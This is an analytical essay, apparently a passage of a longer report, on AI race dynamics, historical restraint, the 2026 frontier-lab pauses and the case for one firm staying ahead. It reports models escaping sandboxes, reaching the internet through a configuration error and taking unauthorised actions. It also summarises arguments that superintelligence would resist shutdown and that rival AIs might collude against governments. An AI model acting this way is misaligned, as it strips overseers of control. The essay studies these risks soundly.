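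These are good reasons to expect that many people will keep trying for a long time, but they don't determine when they will succeed. A person could accept that humanity will eventually build superintelligence and still want to delay it by fifty years. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make their systems behave as intended. To rule out a halt altogether, someone would have to show that nobody can gain even that much time, which is a much harder claim to defend.

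### The race as a game

The claim "If we stop, others will not" combines a forecast of what a rival will do with an assumption about what each side wants. A simple game with invented numbers shows the difference between the two. Two players, who could be countries or firms, each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, they lose most of the gains to rivalry and each gets 1.

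Those payoffs hold only if racing is safe. Suppose instead that if either player races, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with −10. A lone racer's expected payoff is then 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.

| First player | Second player | First player's payoff if racing is safe | First player's expected payoff if racing carries a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 3 | 3 |
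| Races | Restrains | 5 | 2 |
| Races | Races | 1 | −1.2 |
| Restrains | Races | 0 | −2 |

If racing is safe, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by racing, getting 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Trust doesn't help, because a player who was certain the rival would hold back would still gain by racing. Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, uses this game to explain why AI companies acting separately may end up with the worst result for everyone.

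With the 20% risk included, the game becomes an assurance game. If the rival holds back, a player now does better by holding back too, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2. If the rival races, racing is still better, with a payoff of −1.2 instead of −2. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one the players settle into depends on what they expect of each other. If a player believes the rival will hold back with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 5*p* − 2 from restraint and 3.2*p* − 1.2 from racing, so restraint is better when *p* is above about 44%.

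The game changes from one kind to the other when the risk passes about 13% if a catastrophe counts as −10, or about 2% if it counts as −100. Two governments facing the same technology and the same rival can therefore be playing different games, because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is or how bad it would be. If one government sees no danger, it races, and the other, expecting this, races too. Persuading the less worried side that the risk is real may therefore encourage restraint more than any promise by the more worried side.

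Monitoring the rival can make restraint the better choice even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players agree to hold back, and each resumes racing if it catches the other cheating. A cheater gets 5 if it goes unnoticed and 1 if the rival catches it in time. If the chance of being caught in time is *d*, cheating yields 5 − 4*d* on average, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once *d* is above one half.

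Whether anyone could reach that level of detection for AI is uncertain. When Anthropic argued in June that the world should be able to slow frontier development, it conceded that training runs are easier to hide than nuclear facilities and that the temptation to continue in secret would be very strong, according to GSMinfo's *Anthropic закликає пригальмувати гонку ШІ, але лише за умови глобальної домовленості*. Amodei's answer in September was to place outside evaluators inside the firms, with access like that of employees. This could work for a company that lets them in but would do little to expose a secret government project. Mutual restraint is also harder to achieve with more players. If four rivals are each 80% likely to hold back, independently of one another, the chance that they all do is only 41%, below the 44% that the example requires.

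In his November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. Only the first point concerns a race. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he would, he is in an assurance game, and better verification should change his mind. If he wouldn't, rivalry is not his deciding reason, and an agreement with China would not persuade him.

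Basu questions how bad it would be for the United States to hold back alone. He points out that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while it had a monopoly, and that nuclear restraint came after others had the bomb. He thinks the same may be true of AI, so the United States has no reason to develop it at full speed even without a deal. This argument offers some comfort to people who fear that one government will dominate the rest, but less to people who fear loss of control, because a second developer could also lose control of its AI.

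### Technologies that people held back

Past cases of restraint are evidence against the idea that people always build what they can. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022), published in Verfassungsblog, describes strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though many at the time thought their development inevitable. Maas, who studies AI governance, has gathered about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more analysis. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that people who fear a dangerous machine should at least consider preventing anyone from building it while they are still unsure how dangerous it is.

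In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They kept testing underground, where violations of a ban would have been harder to detect. France and China did not join the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty reduced fallout but did not end the arms race.

The history of biological weapons includes both restraint and cheating. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and in 1972 governments agreed on a convention that banned them but had no system of inspection. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme. A country that relies on a rival it cannot inspect risks being cheated in the same way. But American restraint survived the treaty's failure to stop the Soviet programme, partly because American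 planners thought these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so the payoff for racing, in the terms of the game, was low.

No one has confirmed the birth of a cloned human, although Dolly the cloned sheep was born in 1996 and no binding worldwide treaty bans human cloning. Many countries passed their own bans, and there was little demand for it. The history of supersonic airliners partly supports the inevitability argument. The US Congress cut off funding for an American one in 1971, after arguments about cost, noise and the environment, but Britain and France built Concorde anyway. Their lead was worth very little, since Concorde never earned back its development costs.

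One could object that AI is worth far more than any of these. Grace replies that people have also slowed technologies of great economic value for the sake of safety. Her examples, listed in Matuschak's notes on her essay, include medical research, nuclear energy, genetics and geoengineering. These cases show that people sometimes put safety ahead of profit. But in most of them people slowed the work rather than stopping it, and none of the technologies offered its owner the prospect of automating nearly all mental work.

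The list of cases also can't show how often restraint succeeds. Maas argues that historians probably undercount it, because technologies that nobody deployed leave few traces. But some apparent restraint may only reflect technical failure. Electric cars lost to petrol cars early in the twentieth century, and poor batteries are a simpler explanation than any choice to hold them back. The cases do refute the claim that people always build whatever is possible and useful, but they don't establish how likely restraint is for AI. Restraint seems to have lasted best where cheating was easy to see or gained little, and neither condition clearly holds for AI.

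### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 two frontier firms held back some of their own work, though no treaty required it. OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). It paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. In a November statement, OpenAI said it had paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

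Outsiders can't easily tell even when this pause began. OpenAI says it lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which would put the start on 20 September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* dates the decision to 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways while searching federal websites. The difference is only five days, but a rival that had agreed to match the pause would want to know which date was right.

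Anthropic did less in response to its own incidents. In August it suspended some cybersecurity tests and some high-risk training environments after its models took unauthorised actions, and it later resumed most of the training, according to Report's *Axios* (2026), an Azerbaijani agency's summary of Axios's reporting. Its larger delay did not follow an incident. In a post quoted by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the initial stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

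Sceptics doubt that the delay hurt Anthropic much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of Amodei's announcement, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

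The pauses show that a firm at the frontier can stop some of its most valuable work for days or weeks while its rivals carry on, so competition doesn't make all restraint impossible. The pauses are much weaker evidence about long restraint, because 11 days is a small part of a lead of several months. A firm whose model has just broken out also has selfish reasons to stop, such as lawsuits and worried customers, so OpenAI's pauses don't show what it would do if the danger fell mainly on other people. OpenAI says it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs keep to comparable standards, so it is in the position of a player who has to guess *p*.

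A delay also postpones a model without necessarily slowing the pace of later ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. If that is right, a six-week delay forgoes about as much progress as Anthropic made in twelve weeks the year before, which supports Amodei's description of the delay as substantial. But progress can continue at the faster rate once training starts.

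In November Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence lab, said it was "lazy thinking" to believe that superintelligence is bound to come and that the only problem is to make it safe, according to The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*. In a later post, quoted by ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he cited Meta's decision to delay the launch of its Muse AI for months. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian replied that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should intervene, Common Dreams reported. Fithian wants an immediate stop to the training of new frontier models and a deal with China. Wang urged the industry to leave its "default path" but did not say whether Meta is on it, so his statements carry less weight than Meta's delay of Muse.

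### Whether superintelligence means certain doom

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the second claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence would kill everyone if people built it with anything like present methods and understanding. Their prediction is conditional, although people sometimes call them fatalists. They want an international halt, so they must think one is possible.

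Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how developers train AI. Engineers adjust a huge network until its behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing goals into it, and nobody can reliably tell from the result what the system will pursue in new conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect its goals to differ from the intended ones in ways that matter. Whatever those goals were, they argue, a superintelligence would have reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off, and it would be capable enough to succeed. Engineers could not learn from this failure as they usually do, because nobody would survive it.

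Even if all of this is right about the difficulty, it does not make doom certain. For that, Yudkowsky and Soares would also have to establish that no method available before superintelligence arrives will either give it acceptable goals or reveal bad ones in time, and nobody has a theory that establishes this. Palladium's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* (2023) says AI "will probably kill us all", but concedes that nobody has built an AI superior to humans or demonstrated a robust scientific theory of one, so predictions rest on little more than speculation.

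Evidence from current systems doesn't settle the matter either. Amodei says these systems offer almost endless insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. A pessimist can answer that lessons from systems too weak to defeat people may fail on the first system that could. That is a serious reason to distrust reassuring experiments, but it doesn't show that the lessons *will* fail.

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called the belief in inevitable doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", according to Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Zvi thinks Amodei caricatures the people who are more worried than he is. Amodei also accused pessimists of a hidden assumption that a powerful AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *on the adolescence of technology* replied that this is a carefully argued conclusion. The commenter has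 a point, but even a careful argument can't make its conclusion certain when nobody can yet test the premises. Amodei's confidence has a similar weakness. He writes that people can make the risks very small with the right choices, but Zvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely.

Doubting that catastrophe is inevitable doesn't make it acceptable to carry on developing AI. Suppose, for illustration, that carrying on gives a 90% chance of catastrophe and that preparing reduces it to 70%. A halt that worked would be far better than either, but preparation would be well worth having if the halt failed. Dropping safety work would be safe only for someone certain it would fail. The essay *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety*, which supports limits on AI capabilities, similarly argues that researchers should keep working on technical safety even if they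 expect the problem to be hard.

### Whether society will adapt

The history of earlier technologies makes the third claim appealing. According to Daily Sabah, OpenAI has compared AI to electricity and the car, and argues that society can make AI safe with the right guardrails, as it did for cars with seat belts, speed limits and driving licences. The comparison is less reassuring given how long car safety rules took. The United States did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after Ford introduced the Model T, and by then more than a million Americans had died on the roads. Society could adapt because each crash killed only a few people and everyone else could learn from it.

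The claim therefore depends on AI's failures being small enough to survive and slow enough to learn from. That may be true of fraud, bad medical advice and most cyberattacks. Nobody has shown that it is true of an engineered epidemic or a loss of control, where the first failure could be the catastrophe. Basu recalls Bertrand Russell's chicken, which gets used to the farmer's kindness over many mornings and has no evidence that he plans to kill it until the day he wrings its neck.

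People also tend to forget how much work adaptation took. At the end of the 1990s, many computers stored years as two digits and risked failing when 2000 arrived. An ITWeb article uses the episode to show how apocalyptic talk can make a repairable engineering problem seem beyond human control, but it also notes that the repairs took substantial testing and coordination. Someone who said in 1997 that society would cope would have been right only because many programmers worked on the problem instead of assuming that others would fix it.

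*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives a better version of the optimistic view, using a chart that sorts opinions along two axes. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable AI and its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the slowness of organisations.

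Technological determinism, at the top left, is the view that superintelligence will transform society on its own and remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues place many AI chief executives there. They say some of the industry's fiercest critics share the view, since those critics rely mainly on slowing AI's capabilities to keep society safe. The opposite view, at the bottom right, treats existing professions, organisations and rules as fixed and expects technology to fit around them. People who hold it are good at finding bottlenecks, but they can end up defending the status quo for its own sake. Kapoor and colleagues put themselves at the top right, with people who take both AI's potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

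The three positions differ on medicine, for example. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Someone at the bottom right replies that clinical trials take years, no matter how fast AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree but also ask whether institutions can safely speed up trials. They think adaptation requires dramatic changes to institutions and much more resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb harm and recover.

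The chart is useful because it separates two disagreements that people usually treat as one. But a bottleneck slows AI's harms only if the harms have to pass through it. A drug company has to wait for a regulator's approval, but a person who releases a pathogen does not, and an AI system that evades its operators might not either. Determinism may therefore be a better guide to some of AI's dangers than to its benefits. To test part of the question, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents open-ended research to do, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the exercise with newer models, since a different result would make rapid self-improvement more plausible.

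### How belief in inevitability can make itself true

Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes a passage in which the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen write that influential people's belief that technology drives history has real consequences even if the belief is false. The assurance game shows one way this can happen. Suppose two governments each think there is a 30% chance that the other will hold back. That is below the 44% threshold, so both race, and each then sees the other doing what it predicted. With the same technology and payoffs, both would have held back and done better if they had started at 60%.

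Similarly, before any race begins, a government that thinks an agreement is impossible has little reason to fund ways of checking one, so if it later wants an agreement, nobody may know how to verify it. In June Anthropic proposed a global system for suspending frontier development, on the condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Daily Sabah says that people widely regard this as nearly impossible in the near future. That may be true, but part of the reason is that firms and governments have not yet built the means of checking. By November the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would fall far short of inspecting data centres, but it would let the two sides share some of the facts they would need.

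The belief also helps people who sell AI, which gives executives a motive to call AI inevitable. ITWeb argues that if customers and governments think AI is unstoppable, they treat adoption as a race, and anyone who asks about cost or accountability seems to be resisting progress. The money customers and governments then spend makes the technology harder to stop.

The other two claims have different effects. A warning of doom can prevent the outcome it describes, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope theirs will. It becomes self-fulfilling mainly when people also believe that nobody can stop the builders, and so give up on both restraint and safety. Confidence that society will adapt tends to make adaptation less likely, because adaptation depends on people who think it takes work.

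There is also some experimental evidence of a more literal effect. Language models learn from huge collections of text, including much writing about AI behaving badly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on varying amounts of such writing, and found that discussion of AI contributes to misalignment. These models are small, so the result doesn't show that books about doom will make a frontier model dangerous. Developers who worry about the effect can change their training data without asking anyone to stop writing about the risk.

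## Whether one firm will stay ahead for good

People who think the AI race is unavoidable often expect one firm to win it for good, and that belief changes which plans look sensible. If one firm will end up in charge, an engineer who worries about safety might join the most careful one and help it win. A legislature might think it enough to regulate only the leader. A defence ministry would have to plan for a private company that could overpower the state. If the lead instead keeps passing from firm to firm, the engineer's plan fails, the legislature's rules miss much of the danger, and the ministry has less to fear from any one company.

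### Capability, customers and control

A firm can be ahead because its best model is the most capable, because most customers pay it, or because its rivals could not overtake it however hard they tried. Commentators often confuse these meanings, announcing that a firm has won when it tops a ranking or reports record revenue. According to the investment firm Menlo Ventures (2025), OpenAI's share of business use of language models fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, although its models stayed at or near the top in capability for most of that time. A firm could also be far ahead in capability with no customers at all, if it kept its best model to itself.

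In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called lasting control a "decisive strategic advantage", which a project has if its technology and other strengths would let it dominate the world completely. That takes much more than a good lead. Only the United States had atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and its monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world did not stop the Soviet programme.

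### How a short lead could become permanent

Bostrom compares the leader's head start over its nearest rival with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes two months and the rival is three months behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If it takes two years, the rival starts when the leader is only an eighth of the way through, and several projects will probably be making the transition at the same time. Bostrom also thought that people with a decisive advantage might not use it, because a grab for power could fail disastrously and large organisations struggle to agree on one, though an AI pursuing its own goals might not be held back in these ways.

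In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR applies similar reasoning to today's firms. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for a couple of years. But once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months means a much larger difference in capability. Cotra sees a good chance that a firm slightly ahead when AI matches human AI researchers will quickly build AI vastly more powerful than its competitors'.

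A permanent lead would matter for safety because people increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI. Software companies already use it to find flaws before attackers do, and auditors may come to need it to detect automated fraud. If one firm's AI were far better than all the rest, no other firm's AI could check it. If that firm were Anthropic, for example, people might have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude. Police and armed forces would depend on a company that might have trained its AI to obey its chief executive. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

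A reader, Linch, replied under Cotra's essay that governments would more likely nationalise the AI companies, partly or fully. This seems a serious possibility, since the government of the country where the company has its staff and data centres could act before the company became dominant. The danger would remain, though, because the government would then hold the monopoly.

The economics writer Noah Smith finds the idea fanciful. In *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?*, Smith (2026) says he raised doubts about OpenAI's costs and competition with current and former staff, who replied that neither mattered because OpenAI would be first to reach artificial general intelligence. He compares this to Pascal's wager, a bet that makes sense only because the imagined prize is infinite. Publicly, OpenAI says it wants many companies to succeed, not a single winner. Smith's ridicule is a good answer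 to the version he describes, in which a one-day lead is enough to win everything for ever. Cotra's version assumes only a lead of months and a large acceleration of research, so answering it takes evidence about how fast research is going.

### What three months could be worth

Suppose a leading firm is three months ahead of its rival when AI makes the leader's research ten times faster. The rival needs three more months to reach the same point, and in that time the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 30 months.

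The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which is 35 points in thirty months. The record is 174, according to Globaia, a dashboard that uses Epoch's data. A rival whose best model scored 35 points lower would be about level with the best models of late 2024, when OpenAI was releasing its first reasoning models.

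The result depends heavily on what the rival does. In each row below, the leader starts three months ahead, and the figure is the leader's advantage a year after its own research speeds up.

| What happens | Advantage after a year, in months of former progress |
|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 3 |
| The leader speeds up tenfold, and the rival does the same on reaching the same point three months later | 30 |
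| The leader speeds up tenfold and the rival never does | 111 |
| Both speed up tenfold on the same day, because the leader sells its AI to everyone | 3 |
| The leader speeds up tenfold, but the rival copies its methods with a month's delay | 10 |
| Both speed up in turn, but half of all research time goes on experiments that AI cannot shorten | 5.5 |
| Each firm's pace doubles on reaching that point and again every three months | 48 |

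Rivals could plausibly copy the leader because researchers change employers and take ideas with them. A follower can also train its model on the leader's answers, a technique known as distillation, but only while the leader lets outsiders use the model. Chips may matter more than either kind of copying, because they limit how fast a firm can run experiments. If experiments take half of research time and AI does the other half ten times as fast, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could only double the pace. The firm with the most chips would then tend to pull ahead, whether or not it started with the best model.

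The last row comes closest to Cotra's fear, because the difference in capability doubles every quarter even though the rival stays exactly three months behind. But the argument leaves out that the rival reaches every level the leader does, three months later. To make its position permanent, the leader would have to use those months to do something its rivals could not later reverse, such as disabling their data centres, taking control of the chip supply or capturing a government. Bostrom's kind of control therefore requires an aggressive act as well as a lead, unless the rival never speeds up at all.

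METR estimates that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled, which is well short of a tenfold speedup. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. At double the former pace, a three-month lead is worth about six months of progress at the old rate, and the full range puts it between about four and nine months. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more of it. But the public version of its report omits the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the finding that matters most to whether one firm will stay ahead.

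The technologist Ramez Naam reads the evidence differently in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than influential forecasts implied, and he finds that the gap is growing. Both readings could be right, because a laboratory can get faster by using AI for thousands of short tasks even if AI can't yet complete a long project. But the tenfold acceleration probably requires AI to complete long projects, so Naam's data are a reason to doubt that it is close.

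### What it costs to compete

Even without a feedback loop, the cost of a frontier model could keep other firms out. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts that cost in the billions of dollars and says only five companies had been able to pay it by May: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI. It argues that early success brings investment, customers and talented staff, which make further success more likely.

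The sums have grown since. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $895 billion to computing power and OpenAI $750 billion. Their yearly revenues are running at about $81 billion and $70 billion, so each has committed roughly eleven times its current yearly revenue. A start-up can't match that, but such commitments also make the leaders fragile, because a firm that loses its customers will still have to pay for the computing power. Smith points to Yahoo, BlackBerry and Nokia, early leaders that lost their markets even though their industries flourished.

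Having the most chips has not been enough to keep a firm ahead either. In May, Google had almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, but Second Thoughts judged that it could not keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI had built two giant data centres in record time, made little use of one, and was handing it over to Anthropic. So a firm with a good model can get computing power from a firm without one, at least while the owner would rather have the money than use the chips itself. An owner that expected its own AI to take off soon would probably not rent to a rival.

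Second Thoughts described a race between two firms and saw no obvious reason to believe that Meta would ever produce a cutting-edge general model. That forecast was soon out of date. By November, Google had briefly taken first place in one widely used ranking, and Meta had the best score on one of the tests used in that ranking. Only a few firms are at the front, but even careful observers can't tell six months ahead which ones they will be.

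### How close the firms are

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch index for about a year from March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that a model typically keeps it for about seven weeks. These figures seem to track models rather than firms, so they include times when a firm's new model replaced its own earlier one. Globaia finds that the lead has passed from one firm to another 12 times since GPT-4's release, or about once every four months.

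The autumn of 2026 was typical, with the lead changing twice in three weeks. On 27 October the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first in its Intelligence Index with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five firms, including the Chinese company Moonshot, had the best scores on the index's nine component tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took the lead with 60, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with 65. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows that OpenAI was second again by 17 November with a new model. On Epoch's index, Parekh reports Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 174.

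Who is ahead also depends on the test. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it led Epoch's index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. But in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found Fable 5.1 ahead on software engineering, 167 to 164. Cotra's argument depends on which AI is best at AI research, so a general ranking might point to the wrong firm.

Ratings by ordinary users make the firms look closer still. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, uses scores from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote. In March, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another. By the usual formula for chess ratings, voters would prefer a model with a 22-point lead about 53% of the time. DeepSeek, a Chinese firm 79 points below the leader, would win nearly two in five votes against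 it. These scores probably understate the differences between models, since voters may not notice when only one of the two could finish a hard research task.

For a regulator, the most important follower may be an open-weight model, which anybody can download. Once its developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers inside the network, nobody can recall them. A capability therefore stays with firms that a government can supervise for roughly as long as open-weight models take to match the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and *How far behind are open models?* give several estimates of this delay.

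| Who is behind whom | Measure | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones | Epoch index since 2023, from Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | Epoch index since January 2026, from Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | Cybersecurity tests, October 2026, from Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
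| Open-weight models behind closed ones | Tests with public questions, from *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | Tests with private questions, from *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

The longer delays seem more trustworthy, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. In October Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60% of it rested on private questions or hidden answers. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 behind on the new one. Its developer had not yet released the weights, and the best models people could download were 26 points behind. Epoch's figure of four months may also be too short. Epoch equates four months to 8 points, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months.

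All these comparisons leave out models that firms keep for their own use. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not accelerated, and that the acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. Anthropic and OpenAI may have released equally capable models while one of them is months ahead internally, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. A firm would use its best internal models to speed up research, so public rankings are least reliable for measuring the lead that worries Cotra.

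### Why customers don't keep a firm in front

Windows and Facebook kept their positions partly because they were hard to leave. Programs ran only on Windows, and people's friends were on Facebook. But a business that uses AI can usually send the same request to another company's model. Ramp issues corporate cards and can see which AI firms its customers pay. Its *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of switching between OpenAI's coding tool and Anthropic's "minimal".

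In April 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI among those customers for the first time, when 34.4% of businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI. Anthropic had quadrupled its share in a year, according to The Decoder. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic's share was 44.8% and OpenAI's was 40.6%, and that SpaceXAI's had risen from 4.1% to 6.3% in a month. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, expects a three-way race.

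Many businesses pay both leaders and can move their work from one to the other in an afternoon. Earlier in the year, Kharazian found in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share a year before. In the October data, the two firms' shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid any AI company, so at least 28.6% must have paid both.

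The evidence has gaps. Ramp's customers are mostly American, and its figures show what share of them pay each firm, not how much they pay. In a survey of large companies by the investment firm a16z, OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models, while Menlo put OpenAI's share of use at 25%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, so neither is neutral, but they also measured different things. Even a16z found that OpenAI was losing share to Anthropic and Google.

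Cheaper models from trailing firms put some pressure on the leaders. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the best open-weight models can now do much of the coding work on which Anthropic built its revenue. In October the average price of AI on Ramp fell by 21%, perhaps partly because customers moved to cheaper models. But Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had visibly lost business customers to Chinese models.

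Easy switching doesn't guarantee competition, however, because customers would also move quickly to a firm whose AI was clearly more capable. Smith's April piece for Noahpinion, *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, gives a reason why they might have to. If attackers use the best hacking AI, a bank can't defend itself with the second best. The same would apply to lawsuits, trading and fraud prevention, wherever one side's AI works against the other's. Kharazian also calculates that 1% of businesses already provide 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and those businesses have the money and expertise to leave quickly.

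### Whether more developers would be safer

In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) argues that the greatest danger from AI is concentrated power and that broad access to many competing models would reduce it. He considers AI more like the printing press and the internet than nuclear weapons. If many organisations have capable AI, he says, defenders everywhere can find and fix their own weaknesses, no single model's blind spot affects everyone, and developers can use their models to check one another's. He thinks several competing firms would already be much better than one, and that open-weight models would help further.

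In a shorter essay Naam contrasts this with a "Singleton", one all-powerful AI that the most trustworthy people happened to build first. He points out that over-concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a single winner. That is fair to people who would give one company that much power, but less fair to those who want nobody to build such an AI yet, since they aren't asking for a single winner.

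A reader replied that more models also create more possibilities for disaster, and asked Naam to imagine a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. If each developer independently has a 2% chance of a dangerous accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident rises from 2% with one developer to about 18% with ten. The defences that Naam expects from a world of many AIs would have to stop about nine in ten accidents to bring the risk back down to 2%. This calculation leaves out Naam's main worry, which is what a single developer might do with its power.

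Competition may also raise each firm's own chance of an accident. Cotra rejects a policy of keeping several companies at the same level, partly because a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. Rival AIs also might not check one another. Developers train them in broadly similar ways, and Cotra thinks the AIs running two countries' armed forces might cooperate against both governments if both countries' AIs had unintended aims. Naam's mutual checking works only if at least some of the models are trustworthy.

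Misuse is even harder to prevent if several firms stay competitive, because a criminal needs only the least careful supplier. In October Epoch AI found that an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.3, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. This fits Naam's view that software defence will win in the long run, but that attackers adapt faster and intrusions will get worse first. He also points out that many attackers use closed models whose safeguards they have bypassed. His case for defence is more convincing for software than for pathogens, since a defender can send out a software fix in hours but has to manufacture a vaccine.

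Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. He and his critics therefore disagree partly about how likely extinction is. Someone who accepts the experts' median estimate of a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 may already consider the risk material.

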